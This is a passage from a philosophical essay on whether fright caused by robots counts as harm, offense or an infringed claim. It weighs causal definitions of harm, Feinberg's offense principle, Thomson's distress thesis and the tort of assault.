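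On a non-comparative account that puts the line at zero on the invented scale, the woman suffers a harm at −20 because she is badly off. But suppose the robot only makes her jump slightly, and she drops from 5 units a minute to 2. Her walk is now worth 294, so she suffers a harm of 6 on both comparative accounts. On the non-comparative account she suffers none, because she is still having a nice time. Many people will find that result attractive for frights. It is less attractive in Unruh's example of a professor who takes a drug that lowers a very high IQ by a few points. The professor is still extremely clever, but has surely suffered a harm.

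Unruh therefore combines the two approaches in a hybrid account. A person suffers harm if and only if they have less well-being than before or are in a state of ill-being, which is anything below the neutral level. This covers both the professor, who has lost well-being, and someone born with a painful condition, who has lost none but is in a state of ill-being. The slight jump is a harm because the woman loses 3 units of well-being a minute. The serious fright meets both conditions because she falls from 5 units above neutral to 20 below.

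Unruh warns against adding these comparative and non-comparative harms to get (5 × 2) + (20 × 2), which is again 50, because the two kinds have different baselines. A patient whose toothache has eased is better off than before but still badly off, and no single sum can show whether the patient is in a harmed state overall. Of these accounts, Unruh's counts the most frights as harms, since it includes any fright that lowers a person's well-being or leaves them below neutral.

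### Does a harm have to matter much?

Such generosity may seem to make harm too cheap. In a 2012 article, Bradley proposed seven requirements for a theory of harm, and Rabenberg sets them out. Five of them seem fairly harmless:

- It should fit clear cases.
- It should apply to many kinds of beings.
- It should not assume that harming is wrong.
- It should explain what all harms have in common.
- It should not depend on one theory of well-being.

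Bradley also required that harm be worth caring about when we think about our own good, and that it be important enough for "deontological restrictions", which are moral rules against doing something even when it would bring about more good. A critic could use the last requirement, normative importance, to argue that a two-minute fright is not a harm, because a strict rule against ever making a stranger jump would be silly.

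Rabenberg replies that the requirement is ambiguous. If it means only that there is some moral reason not to cause harm, he accepts it, and a fright easily meets it, because everyone has some reason not to scare strangers. A stronger requirement would rule out minor harms, and would be hard to reconcile with Bradley's own requirement that a theory should not assume that harming is wrong.

Rabenberg seems right that a harm can be minor. A paper cut is a harm even though it matters little. Hanna plausibly explains the opposite intuition by suggesting that people expect every harm to be grave because the worst harms come to mind most easily. However, this reply only removes one argument against counting frights as harms, and does not show that fear is a harm, like a paper cut, rather than merely unpleasant, like boredom.

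Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved ones. One could try this with a fright by recording how bad it felt, how long it lasted and who caused it, without asking whether it was a harm. But laws and safety rules already use the word "harm", so somebody will have to interpret it.

### A definition written for autonomous systems

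That was one reason Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) attempted a formal definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They noted that the European Commission's proposal for an AI law referred to "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that automated systems, unlike people, have no informal understanding of harm to rely on. Their definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. They add a utility u for each outcome and a default utility d with which to compare the actual outcome.

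Suppose someone did x and the outcome was o. Then x harmed a person if two conditions hold:

- **H1:** u(o) < d, so the outcome was worse for the person than the default.
- **H2:** There is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

A further condition, H3, defines strict harm by requiring that the person would not have ended up even worse off if x′ had happened instead.

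H2 uses "caused" in a technical sense, under which the robot caused the woman's fright even though the dog would have frightened her without it. To test for causation, we remove the robot from the model, but we may hold some other facts as they actually were. The dog did not in fact startle the woman, because the robot got there first. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the robot, she stays calm, so the robot caused her fright. Beckers and colleagues treat preemption the same way in Bradley's example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him.

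The falling sign case is similar. If we hold fixed that the sign missed her and remove the robot, she has a calm walk worth 300, so with a default of 300 the robot harmed her. But without the robot the sign would actually have hit her, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict about a self-driving car that steers into a fence, mildly injuring its driver, to avoid a worse crash. The manufacturer can admit the harm and still claim it was justified.

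In the street case, without dogs or signs, the robot's standing behind the woman made her walk worth 250 instead of 300, so H2 holds. Whether the robot harmed her, and how much, then depends on the default. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measure the amount of harm by subtracting the actual utility from either the default or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. If the result is negative, the harm is zero.

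| Default for an hour's walk | A reason for choosing it | Harm when the walk is worth 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Pedestrians should be able to walk undisturbed | 50 |
| 270 | Streets normally involve some annoyance | 20 |
| 240 | Streets normally involve an occasional fright | None |

Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing a default. If Batman decides not to give Robin some golf clubs, he does not harm him, because Robin had no reason to expect any. If Batman doesn't tip an American waiter, he harms the waiter, because the default there is to receive a tip. They regard this flexibility as a strength, since it lets people with different defaults see where they disagree. The woman and the operator might agree about the robot, her fear and what caused it, and disagree only about what she could reasonably expect on the street.

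For frights, though, the main difficulty is choosing the default. If it depends on what usually happens, a company could make its robots count as harmless by frightening people so often that everyone came to expect it. The woman would feel just as bad, but the default would have fallen from 300 to 240. If the default depends on what people are entitled to, the company can't lower it this way, but we need a moral theory of what pedestrians are entitled to before we can say whether she was harmed. The second reading is better, but it leaves the definition settling questions of causation much more fully than the question of whether a fright is a harm.

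### Rival formulas and later work

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action instead of a default utility. In a simple case, the harm is how much better off the person would have been if that action had been taken. If the default is to keep the robot indoors, the fright is a harm of 50. If the default is the education centre's usual practice of showing it in the street, the operator took the default action and the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor can take the default action and still harm a patient, for example by following the guidelines and giving a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction.

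The two approaches also differ over which alternatives to consider. Imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment, so the first harms nobody and the second harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options and conclude that the treatments harm 16% and 20%. The first treatment now counts as harmful because most of those who die after it would have lived with the second. If a delivery robot frightened a pedestrian, their method would compare what happened with a footpath without the robot, and also with the robot chiming or hanging back, if either would have spared her the fear.

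Beckers and colleagues' account of causation has a known weakness, which Richens and colleagues also raise. Suppose an officer must decide whether to order two soldiers to shoot, and one of them is a spy who will do the opposite of what the officer says, so the victim dies either way. It sounds right to say that an officer who gives the order causes the death, but much less right to say this of an officer who refuses to give it, yet the two cases have the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the expanded 2024 version of their paper, but set it aside because it affects theories of causation generally.

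*Quantifying Harm*, also expanded since 2022, replaces the single default with a range. Outcomes below the range are harms, outcomes above it are benefits, and outcomes inside it are neither. In the paper's example, people expect a child's birthday present to cost between $15 and $20. A range from 240 to 310 for an hour's walk would allow for frights that are unpleasant but not harmful, though we would still need to decide where the range should start.

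Much of the later argument has been about medicine. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that if "first, do no harm" means giving patients a due standard of care, it cannot mean avoiding counterfactual harm, since a patient may do worse with treatment than without it. Similarly, a robot's operator may take every reasonable precaution and still frighten someone. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) responds to Mueller and Pearl's claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect certain harmful treatments. It argues that an analysis based on hypothetical experiments, given the same information, always leads to the same conclusion about whether there is harm.

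*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows that comparing options in pairs by the counterfactual harm they do can produce a circular ranking. The same thing can happen with delivery robots. Three pedestrians rank a company's three possible robot routes from least to most frightening. Ann's order is A, B, C, Ben's is B, C, A, and Cleo's is C, A, B. Switching from A to C makes only Ann worse off, switching from C to B makes only Cleo worse off, and switching from B to A makes only Ben worse off. Each switch also helps the other two people, so a company that follows a rule of harming the fewest people will always have a reason to change routes.

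AI researchers have mostly kept the causal analysis and simplified the default. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adapts the account by Beckers and colleagues to what outsiders can predict about an AI agent, but judges harm against a baseline decision that had a good outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers systems that learn by trial and error, and calculates what proportion of people do worse under an action that is better on average. This calculation could reveal a delivery policy that pleases most pedestrians and terrifies a few, but only if the measured outcome includes fear. A harm rate based only on collisions and late parcels would not count the woman who ran from the robot in Moscow.

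## Fright as an offense

Feinberg's definition of harm leaves out most passing frights, but the offense principle he added in *Offense to Others* (1985) could justify banning some of them. Under this principle, the state has a good reason to forbid conduct if a ban would probably be effective in preventing serious offense to others and no other means would work as well without greater drawbacks, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. According to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense*, he wanted any punishment to be light, something like a parking ticket.

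### Why Feinberg added a second principle

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg borrows Louis Schwartz's example of a lurid billboard in Times Square that teaches passers-by about sexual techniques. Nobody is likely to prove that the billboard injures people who see it as they leave the subway, but Feinberg thought even the most dedicated liberal would struggle to defend the advertiser's freedom to put it there. If the billboard does no harm, the case for taking it down must rest on something other than harm.

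He was nevertheless wary of the principle, because people take offense at advertisements, inane chatter and, out of prejudice, innocent behaviour. He wanted it to cover only conduct likely to offend almost everybody. It could also cover conduct that is offensive only in the wrong setting, such as nudity in public.

Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, explains that Feinberg's later argument rests on liberty. Feinberg compared being offended to enduring a nuisance such as a stench or a piercing noise, which may do no harm but makes it hard to work or rest in a place people can't reasonably be expected to leave. Offensive conduct similarly "commandeers one's attention from the outside" (quoted in Simpson), so that people have to drop what they were doing and cope, which a startle very effectively makes them do.

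This argument makes it harder for Feinberg to keep offense separate from harm. He also held that people have an interest in liberty, so anything that impairs their liberty seems to set back an interest. Simpson finds it peculiar, on its face, to deny that people have an interest in not being offended, but leaves the question aside. Perhaps the difference is one of degree, since a distraction leaves all of a person's options open and only briefly spoils their use of them.

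### The bus ride

Feinberg supported the principle by asking readers to imagine a bus ride to an important appointment, during which the other passengers do a series of appalling but apparently harmless things. Brubaker, who reviewed the book in 1986, counts thirty-one stories in six groups. In one, a passenger scrapes their fingernails down a slate. In others, diners eat excrement and mocking mourners smash a corpse's face, and ten of the stories involve sexual acts. Anyone who thinks that only harm can justify a ban must either tolerate all this on public transport or insist that it is harmful. According to Brubaker, Feinberg generally argued this way, showing readers that rejecting a claim would mean giving up other beliefs they wanted to keep.

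Some of the stories concern fear. The encyclopedia entry *Joel Feinberg* mentions conduct "based on fear, anger, humiliation, boredom or frustration". In one story, a passenger juggles what looks like a hand grenade and leers at the people near him. The grenade is a toy and he is harmless, but he wants them to think otherwise.

His neighbours are frightened but not endangered or injured, and Feinberg counts their fright as an offense. This fits the MIT OpenCourseWare passage, which lists anxiety and "certain kinds of responsive anger and fear". Brubaker's summary of the bus ride also mentions anxiety, which suggests that Simester and von Hirsch were wrong to read Feinberg as excluding anxiety. The word "certain" implies that some fears are not offenses, presumably those severe enough to cause harm.

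### The balancing test

Nearly anything can offend someone, so without limits the offense principle could justify almost any ban. Feinberg therefore asked legislators to weigh the seriousness of the offense against the reasonableness of the conduct, a method he took from private nuisance law.

The seriousness of an offense depends on how intense the reaction is, how long it lasts and how widely people share it. An offense is less serious if people can easily avoid it, like a pornographic film shown only inside an adult cinema. Feinberg also disregarded offense when the person had accepted the risk of it, much as he held that nobody can be "wrongfully harmed by conduct to which he has fully consented", in the words of *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011). He discounted reactions that came from unusual susceptibility.

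On the other side, conduct is more reasonable the more it matters to the person doing it and the more value it has for society. Feinberg valued free discussion so highly that he thought an opinion should never be suppressed for being offensive, although an offensive manner of expressing it sometimes could be. Conduct is less reasonable if the person could do it at another time or place with less offense, if they act out of spite, or if it does not suit the locality. Because Feinberg presumed in favour of liberty, he thought a ban was justified only if the reasons for it strongly outweighed the reasons against it.

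| Factor | Street case | Following case |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Sharp enough to leave her feeling ill | Enough to make the pedestrian hurry |
| Duration | Seconds of startle, perhaps minutes of fear | A minute or more of growing fear |
| Extent | Few people mind the robot, but almost anyone might jump on finding it behind them | Many pedestrians would worry, though some would get used to it |
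| Avoidability | None, since she did not know it was there | She can turn off, but only by giving up her route |
| Accepted risk | No | No |
| Unusual susceptibility | None for the jump, possibly some for the illness | None known |
| Importance to the actor | An outing to show off the robot | Part of the company's daily business |
| Social value | Some entertainment and education | Deliveries that people want |
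| Alternatives | An open square, or staff walking ahead | Overtaking, stopping or hanging back |
| Motive | No malice | No malice |
| Locality | A neighbourhood street in the evening | A footpath that people use for walking |

The extent of the offense depends on how we describe the conduct. Showing a humanoid robot in public offends few people, to judge by the education centre's earlier outings, but almost anybody might jump if the conduct is letting the robot stand close behind them without their knowledge. Feinberg's view of public nudity supports the second, narrower description, because he allowed that an innocent thing can be offensive in the wrong setting. Under that description, the test can support only a rule about where the robot stands, not a ban on showing it.

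The discount for unusual susceptibility could mean disregarding the Macau woman's night in hospital, because she was in her seventies and a younger person might have jumped and walked on. That seems harsh, since older people use the streets too. The dissertation *Offensive Conduct* criticises the legal idea of a "standard person" for neglecting natural vulnerabilities, and argues that the law should routinely consider the interests of groups who share them. On that view, the discount might apply to someone with a rare terror of machines, but not to someone who is simply old.

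Even without the discount, the street case does not justify a prohibition. The woman did not choose the fright and could not have avoided it, and the operator could easily have shown the robot elsewhere. But the fright was short, the operator meant no harm, and the principle covers only serious offense. The principle also requires a ban to be necessary. The police in Macau dealt with the matter by reminding the operator to take care, and if such reminders work, a ban is unnecessary.

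The case for regulation is stronger when a robot follows a pedestrian. She is afraid for longer, and the company could spare her by having the robot overtake or drop back, which would delay it by a few seconds. Deliveries are useful, but keeping pace with a frightened person contributes nothing to them. The balance therefore favours requiring robots to keep their distance, but not banning delivery robots. As Simpson notes, restrictions on the time and place of offensive acts are easier to defend than prohibitions.

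Whether a fright is a harm or an offense matters partly because it determines whether people's ability to avoid the fright counts against regulating it. Simester and von Hirsch observe that assaults on 15th Street can't be defended on the ground that anyone can walk safely down 14th. So if the robot harms the people it follows, the company can't answer their complaints by pointing to another footpath. If it only offends them, a pleasant alternative route weakens the case for a rule.

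### Is a frightened person offended?

In everyday speech, to be offended is to feel wronged and resent it. Feinberg recognised this narrow sense but used a broader one. The woman in the street case was not offended in the narrow sense when she jumped, because she had not had time to blame anyone. The woman in Macau went on to shout at the robot, which sounds like resentment, but the robot had no motive and could not have shown her disrespect. If she had reason to resent anyone, it was the operator, and that resentment would have been an unpleasant state separate from the startle.

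Simpson distinguishes raw offense, which is immediate and unreflective, from processed offense, which lasts longer and depends on how the person interprets the episode. Suppose Ann unexpectedly sees a man's genitals in public. Her first reaction will be much the same whether he is a flasher or a sportsman whose clothes have slipped, but she is far more likely to be seriously troubled afterwards if he is a flasher. A startle resembles Ann's first reaction and arguably involves even less thought.

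The pedestrian's fear does depend on what she thinks the robot following her is doing, but she sees it as dangerous rather than insulting, which is a different complaint. If she learned that it could not hurt her, she would probably stop being afraid but might still be just as annoyed with the company. An apology might reduce her annoyance, but it would do little for her fear while the robot was still behind her. Feinberg's example of a passenger with a toy grenade makes fear look more like other offenses than it is, because the passenger intends to frighten people and so gives them reason to resent him as well as to be afraid.

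Most frights caused by robots are more like nuisances. A smell can spoil someone's afternoon without making them resent anybody. *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* describes nuisances as the regrettable side effects of productive but conflicting uses of land. Similarly, when a delivery robot alarms pedestrians, their fear is a side effect of something useful the company is doing.

Feinberg thought nuisance was a poor model for what he called profound offenses, such as the mutilation of a corpse, which can upset people who merely know about them. According to Brubaker, people are profoundly offended by an act because they think it is wrong, whereas they call an ordinary offense wrong because it offends them. A fright is clearly an ordinary offense, since someone who only reads about the Macau robot may disapprove but is not startled.

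Even so, a nuisance usually goes on for some time in a place where people need to be, while a single startle is over in moments. Brubaker reports that Feinberg considered hearing an unwanted obscenity on the radio a "mosquito bite", too trivial for the law and easy to stop by switching the radio off. Many startles are about as trivial, although the woman in Macau could not end hers as easily. The comparison with nuisance works better for a robot that keeps alarming people on the same footpath.

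Fright could be an offense and still matter more than some harms. Oraegbunam (2020), in *A Critique of the Independence of the 'Offense Principle'*, quotes Feinberg as holding that "offense is surely a less serious thing than harm", but also that offenses have a scale of their own. The first claim is plausible only as a generalisation, since ten minutes of terror is worse than the theft of a cheap umbrella, even if only the theft sets back an interest. Oraegbunam doubts that we can keep the two categories apart, because anything that causes discomfort can cause harm. But Feinberg could accept that an offense sometimes causes harm without accepting that the offense is itself a harm.

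### Does an offense need a wrong?

Simester and von Hirsch object that an unpleasant reaction, however widespread, is not enough for an offense, a point von Hirsch had explored in his own 2000 article. If a stranger's garish orange tie gets on your nerves, you need some further reason to call it offensive, because he has no general obligation to spare your taste. You might have one if he were a friend who wore it to your birthday party knowing you hate orange, or if the two of you were about to spend three months in a submarine. For criminal law, they look for conduct that treats people without respect or consideration, such as a gross insult. A naked man on a bus disregards the terms on which people there expect to deal with each other, while one on a nudist beach does not, even if he may cause the same dismay.

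Some critics of Feinberg's test argue that punishment expresses blame, and that people do not deserve blame merely because others dislike what they do. They also worry that the test can make conduct punishable just because the public has grown less tolerant of it. If enough people became irritated enough by beggars, the test could support a ban on begging. Similarly, a town that came to detest robots could use that as a reason to remove them from the pavements.

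Feinberg required offensive conduct to be wrongful, but this requirement is easy to meet because he thought that producing an offended state in someone without justification or excuse is always a wrong. He also thought it would be dangerous, and contrary to liberal principles, for officials to decide which emotions are reasonable. He considered it reasonable to ban conduct that has hardly any value and predictably causes intense offense to virtually everyone, even if their sensibilities are unreasonable.

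The worry about changing public taste is fairly weak for startle, since people cannot persuade one another to jump at the sight of beggars. The point about blame is stronger. The operator expressed no attitude towards the woman by letting the robot wait behind her. If he had no idea it might startle her, it is hard to see what he did that deserves censure. If he had already watched several people jump at the same corner and carried on regardless, he would have been inconsiderate even without any ill will. On this account, a fright is an offense only when it results from someone's failure to treat the frightened person with proper consideration.

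A regulator can avoid part of the objection by using a milder tool than criminal law. It can issue permits that require robots to stay two metres from pedestrians without blaming anyone, and fine an operator a small amount for disregarding a known rule. Simester and von Hirsch are discussing criminal prohibitions, and they doubt that even wrongful offense can justify one unless it also leads to some harm, such as people no longer using a park.

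### Could a rule against frights produce more of them?

Simpson accepts that being offended can impair people's liberty, but thinks that laws against offense may make people more offended (the Backfiring Problem). Whether raw offense fades or becomes a grievance depends on how people interpret it, which depends partly on which reactions their society treats as justified. Law influences those attitudes; smoking regulations, for example, helped make cigarettes seem seedy. A law against offensive conduct therefore encourages people to regard their feelings of affront as important, and some will feel more affronted than they would have without it. Simpson admits that the argument depends partly on how the empirical facts turn out.

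One reply is that nuisance laws do not seem to make people more sensitive to noise. Simpson answers that loud noises and foul smells bother people in much the same way across cultures, whereas what offends them varies widely. But startle is more like noise than offense, because the reflex happens before a person interprets what caused it. A rule about robots approaching from behind is therefore unlikely to make anyone jump more.

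People can more easily learn to fear a robot that follows them. If a city announced that pedestrians needed protection from delivery robots, some might start to feel threatened by robots they would otherwise have ignored. But a rule requiring robots to overtake or hold back would help pedestrians predict what a robot behind them would do, which might make them less afraid. Without evidence, there is no good reason to assume the first effect would be larger.

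Feinberg's principle also requires a ban to be effective, so a law that created more offense than it prevented would fail his test. Simpson acknowledges this and allows that a law might deter more offense than it generates. The Backfiring Problem is therefore more a reason to doubt that many laws would satisfy the principle than a refutation of it.

Sometimes it may not matter if a law makes people more indignant. Simpson's example is sexual harassment, where regulation may lead victims to rightly take seriously feelings they used to play down. Similarly, if an operator drives a robot at strangers to make them scream, there is nothing wrong with a law that makes the strangers angrier about it. Simpson doubts that this point helps with the major public conflicts over offense, because people disagree about whether anyone did wrong. Many would defend a company whose robot frightened somebody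 during an ordinary delivery, though few would defend the prankster.

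## Whether people have a claim not to be frightened

A pedestrian who runs from a delivery robot may object that the company ignored her right to walk home in peace, regardless of what the state is entitled to ban. Philosophers call this kind of right a claim. One person holds a claim against another, who must do or not do something and infringes the claim by failing to comply.

Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, argued that people have a claim that others not harm them, and another that others not cause them certain kinds of distress. Those kinds do not include most fear. If Thomson is right, the company may have behaved badly, but it did not infringe any claim the pedestrian had unless a law or promise protected her.

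Claims matter because they limit what people may do even for a good purpose. Thomson argues that you may not cause one person pain to spare five others a comparable pain. A large enough benefit can still justify infringing a weak claim. But if the pedestrian has no claim at all, her fear is just one disadvantage to weigh against the benefit to everyone who receives a parcel.

### Damage and distress

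Thomson holds that harm is damage. A broken arm is a harm because the arm stops working properly, and abuse that leaves a child unable to deal normally with other people harms the child's mind. Disfigurement is also a harm, even if it impairs nothing. An impairment is more serious the longer it lasts and the larger the part the lost ability played in the person's life, so a broken finger is a more serious harm to a violinist than to a mathematician. Thomson compares people with how they were before, not with how they would otherwise have been, so it would make no difference that a dog's bark was about to frighten the person anyway.

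Thomson calls any feeling that a person dislikes having at the time "distress". In her view, the pain of a broken finger does not make the harm any graver unless the pain also makes the finger less useful. Grief is not a harm either, although she would rather break a finger than suffer profound and lasting grief. So a feeling can matter a great deal without being a harm. Distress can still cause harm, for example when grief leaves somebody unable to function.

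Thomson sets no minimum duration for an impairment, so even the brief confusion after a startle might just qualify as damage, though it would usually be negligible. The pedestrian has a stronger complaint about the distress.

Thomson distinguishes feelings that depend on a belief from feelings that don't. If a bull is charging at you, you are afraid only because you believe it is charging. Thomson calls such feelings belief-mediated, and they include embarrassment, insult and grief as well as fear. But if a dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has worked, the pain does not depend on any belief. The same is true of nausea, dizziness and the smell of rotten fish. Anxiety can be either kind, since a student may be anxious because she believes an exam is coming, or may be anxious about nothing in particular.

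According to Thomson's Distress Thesis, we have a claim against others that they not cause us distress, if the distress doesn't depend on a belief. If someone stands under your bedroom window scraping chalk on a slate, you seem to have a complaint against them, even though they have not touched you, damaged you or interfered with your property. It also seems wrong to save one person's life by giving another ten years of nausea. Thomson thinks we have no such claim when the distress does depend on a belief, however unpleasant it is.

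### The case against a claim

One argument for excluding it starts from the fact that people can be afraid, insulted or grief-stricken for bad reasons:

1. A person can have a belief-mediated feeling irrationally, because either the belief or the attitude behind it is irrational.
2. Someone who causes such an irrational feeling does not infringe a claim.
3. So people have no general claim against others that they not cause belief-mediated distress.

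In one of Thomson's examples, you sneeze, and I am terrified because I irrationally think you are trying to give me cancer. In another, you point out three bits of lint on my carpet, and I feel profound grief. My belief about the lint is sensible, but my attitude to carpets isn't. You have infringed no claim of mine in either case.

Thomson recognises that this does not settle what to say about rational fear. Perhaps everyone has a claim not to be frightened, and people who are irrationally afraid forfeit it. A further argument is therefore needed, and Thomson finds one in people's ability to steel themselves:

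1. Suppose that causing belief-mediated distress infringes a claim.
2. You must commit a trespass, meaning an intrusion on someone's body, against either A or B. The trespass against B would be slightly worse, but only A would be distressed, because B has steeled himself.
3. On this supposition, the trespass against A infringes an extra claim, so it would be morally preferable to choose B.
4. But it is not morally preferable to choose B.
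5. So causing belief-mediated distress does not infringe a claim.

Premise 4 is appealing because, without it, B would become the preferred victim just for having learned to cope. Thomson imagines a judge who pinches a young lawyer's nose in court. The lawyer's claim against the judge is no weaker if he despises the judge too much to feel insulted.

The argument is less persuasive when there is no trespass. Suppose a delivery robot has to pass close behind one of two pedestrians, one of whom repairs robots for a living and would not be bothered. The company should surely send it behind her, and she could hardly complain that this was unfair. Thomson could agree, because there can be reasons not to frighten people even if they have no claim not to be frightened, just as there are reasons not to be rude or annoying. But the example shows how much the plausibility of premise 4 depends on the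 trespass.

Other philosophers doubt that the ability to steel oneself distinguishes fear from pain. *Law, Science, and the Injured Mind* (Persad 2016) reports Alan Wertheimer's point that an airport baggage handler can wear ear plugs to avoid the distress of loud noise, but that it may be hard to steel oneself against a fear of Dobermans. Anthony Ellis notes that how much a punch in the stomach hurts depends a good deal on what the victim does. Wertheimer adds that people who can reduce their own distress should not necessarily have to. The robot might lose a few seconds by hanging back, but a nervous pedestrian might need months to get used to the robot.

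Cornford (2012) gives a more direct counterexample in *Criminalising Anti-Social Behaviour*. A pilot amuses himself by flying a full airliner towards a tall building and turning away at the last second. He is so skilled that nobody is in danger, but he terrifies the passengers and presumably the people in the building. Their fear depends on a belief, yet he clearly has a duty not to cause it. Cornford concludes that some distress creates no such duty because the belief behind it is unreasonable, not because it depends on a belief.

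Thomson could say that the airline made a commitment to its passengers when it sold them tickets, but the office workers in the building bought none. A better reply is that the pilot acts wrongly without infringing any claim the workers have. Thomson says much the same about a gunman who shoots at someone and misses. But this view implies that the office workers have less to complain about than the person kept awake by the chalk, which is very hard to accept.

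Thomson says we can settle whether people have a claim against pain by considering whether we may cause it to one person to spare five others, but this test also has a difficulty. Thomson raises the same question about embarrassment, but moves on to the difference between the two kinds of distress without answering it. It also seems that an operator may not terrify one pedestrian to spare five others equal terror. Either the test supports a claim against terror as well, or it shows only that an act is wrong, in which case it does not establish a claim against pain.

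### Why belief might still matter

Thomson had a good reason for distinguishing belief-mediated distress from other distress. The American legal scholar Robert Bork had compared a Connecticut law against contraceptives with an ordinance against smoke. He argued that contraceptives caused the majority "anguish" and that the Constitution gave judges no basis for ranking that anguish below other people's gratifications. Thomson suspects that most of us rather enjoy moral indignation, but replies that even if it is distressing, it is belief-mediated and gives the majority no claim, whereas smoke that makes people nauseous does infringe a claim. Persad notes that Vincent Samar later used the distinction similarly, rejecting bans on same-sex marriage because there was no credible evidence that such marriages harm anyone in a way that does not depend on belief.

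If it made no difference whether distress depended on a belief, residents outraged by the very idea of robots on their pavements would have the same kind of claim against the company as residents kept awake by the motors. Cornford's test can exclude the outrage only if someone judges the beliefs behind it unreasonable. Feinberg thought it dangerous to let officials make such judgments about emotions, and the danger is greatest when the beliefs concern morality or religion.

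Whether a fear is reasonable is usually a more factual question than whether indignation is. It depends on what the person could see and what they could be expected to know about the machine, and courts routinely answer questions like that. So one can agree with Thomson that indignation gives nobody a claim and still think that reasonable fear does.

### The person on the ladder

Even Thomson thinks that people sometimes have a claim not to be frightened, because fright can cause harm. In *The Realm of Rights*, A is standing on a ladder. If B shouts "I'm coming to get you!", A will take fright, topple off and be hurt. The argument then runs as follows:

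1. A has a claim against B that B not cause A harm.
2. If B frightens A, B will thereby cause A harm.
3. If someone has a claim that you not do one thing, and by doing another you would thereby do it, they also have a claim that you not do the other.
4. So A has a claim against B that B not frighten A.

Thomson calls premise 3 the Means Principle for Claims and adds that the claim in the conclusion is at least as strong as the one in premise 1. If A has a claim that B not frighten A, then A also has a claim that B not shout, since B frightens A by shouting.

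The argument fails if a person on a ladder is startled by a robot but keeps hold and climbs down unhurt, as in the earlier case, because Premise 2 is then false. The robot exposed them to a risk of harm, but Thomson denies that imposing a risk is in itself an infringement. They may still have a claim against being startled, because being startled does not depend on a belief. But they would have had the same claim on the pavement, and it seems wrong that being on a ladder should add nothing to their complaint.

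Thomson mentions another exception, which could be very large. We have no claim against belief-mediated distress except insofar as it causes us harm or distress that needs no belief. Thomson lists nausea among the feelings that need no belief, and strong fear sometimes makes people nauseous. A pedestrian whom a robot frightens until she feels nauseous would therefore have a claim, but one who is just as frightened without feeling nauseous would not. Thomson could avoid this by classing nausea that comes from a frightening belief as belief-mediated too, but then it is unclear what the exception is for.

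### Half of a fright

In the street case, the woman jumps without needing to believe anything. If she dislikes the jolt, as most people would, the operator has infringed a claim of hers, whether or not he was at fault. Her fear a moment later depends on what she thinks the machine is and what it might do, so she has no claim against that. Thomson's division therefore gives her a claim covering only about the first second, although the fear may last longer and be far more unpleasant.

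The claim she does have is also weak. Thomson holds that a claim is stronger the worse its infringement makes things for the person, but expressly excludes belief-mediated distress from that measure. A minute of terror after the jump would therefore not strengthen the woman's claim.

The pedestrian followed by a robot has no claim unless her fear makes her ill or injures her. The visitors to the haunted house may not even be distressed. Thomson counts a feeling as distress only if the person dislikes having it, and points out that some people like the mild pain of drinking very hot coffee. Similarly, a visitor who enjoys being frightened is not distressed, though one who hates it may be.

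The oddest results concern the industrial arm. A worker who does not know the arm's reach is afraid because they believe it might hit them. If a worker who does know its reach is also afraid, belief does not explain that fear. So the worker who knows there is no danger seems to have a claim not to be frightened, while the worker with good reason to expect an injury seems to have none, unless the swing also makes them jump.

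### Fear without the belief

Thomson might deny that a worker who knows the arm will stop short can be afraid of it. Perhaps people are afraid only when they believe, at some level, that they are in danger. But then the worker believes both that the arm will hit them and that it won't. The worker would bet a month's wages that the arm will stop short, which is evidence of the second belief, while the only evidence of the first is the fear it is supposed to explain.

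Phobias and the visitor's fear on the platform over the Grand Canyon raise the same problem. Philosophers call such emotions recalcitrant. Many people who are terrified of spiders will agree that the one in the bath is harmless, so telling them that it is often does little good. Treatment commonly involves gradual exposure to the feared thing, and its purpose is unlikely to be correcting a belief they do not hold.

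Thomson's irrationality argument assumes that the distress people can have irrationally is also the distress that depends on belief. Phobias are a counterexample. If someone fears a spider they know is harmless, their fear is irrational if any fear is, but it doesn't depend on a belief that the spider is dangerous. If a company built a delivery robot with eight legs, a customer with a phobia of spiders might therefore have a claim not to be frightened by it that a customer who mistakenly believed it was dangerous would lack.

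Thomson could redraw the line to exclude any feeling that depends on how a situation strikes the person, whether or not they believe it is as it seems. Neither worker would then have a claim against the fear, and only startle would still be protected. This line is tidier, but the reasons for it are weaker. People plausibly bear some responsibility for their beliefs, but they have much less control over what terrifies them against their better judgment.

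The conclusion that requires giving up the least is that pain and startle are good candidates for protection because nearly everyone is vulnerable to them and cannot help it, not because they require no belief. Reasonable fear is much the same, since an ordinary person with good evidence of danger can hardly help being afraid. Idiosyncratic fear is harder to include, because others cannot be expected to organise their lives around it.

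### What the law of assault protects

The common law has long protected a state of mind that depends on belief. The tort of assault, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue, does not require physical contact. In an English case from 1348, a court awarded damages after a man swung a hatchet at a tavern keeper's wife and missed.

The elements vary between jurisdictions, but they are roughly these:

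- **Intent:** the defendant means to make harmful or offensive contact with someone, or to make them expect it.
- **Apprehension:** the other person does expect such contact. Many courts also require the expectation to be reasonable.
- **Imminence:** the person expects the contact at once, not next week.
- **Causation:** the defendant's conduct brings the expectation about.

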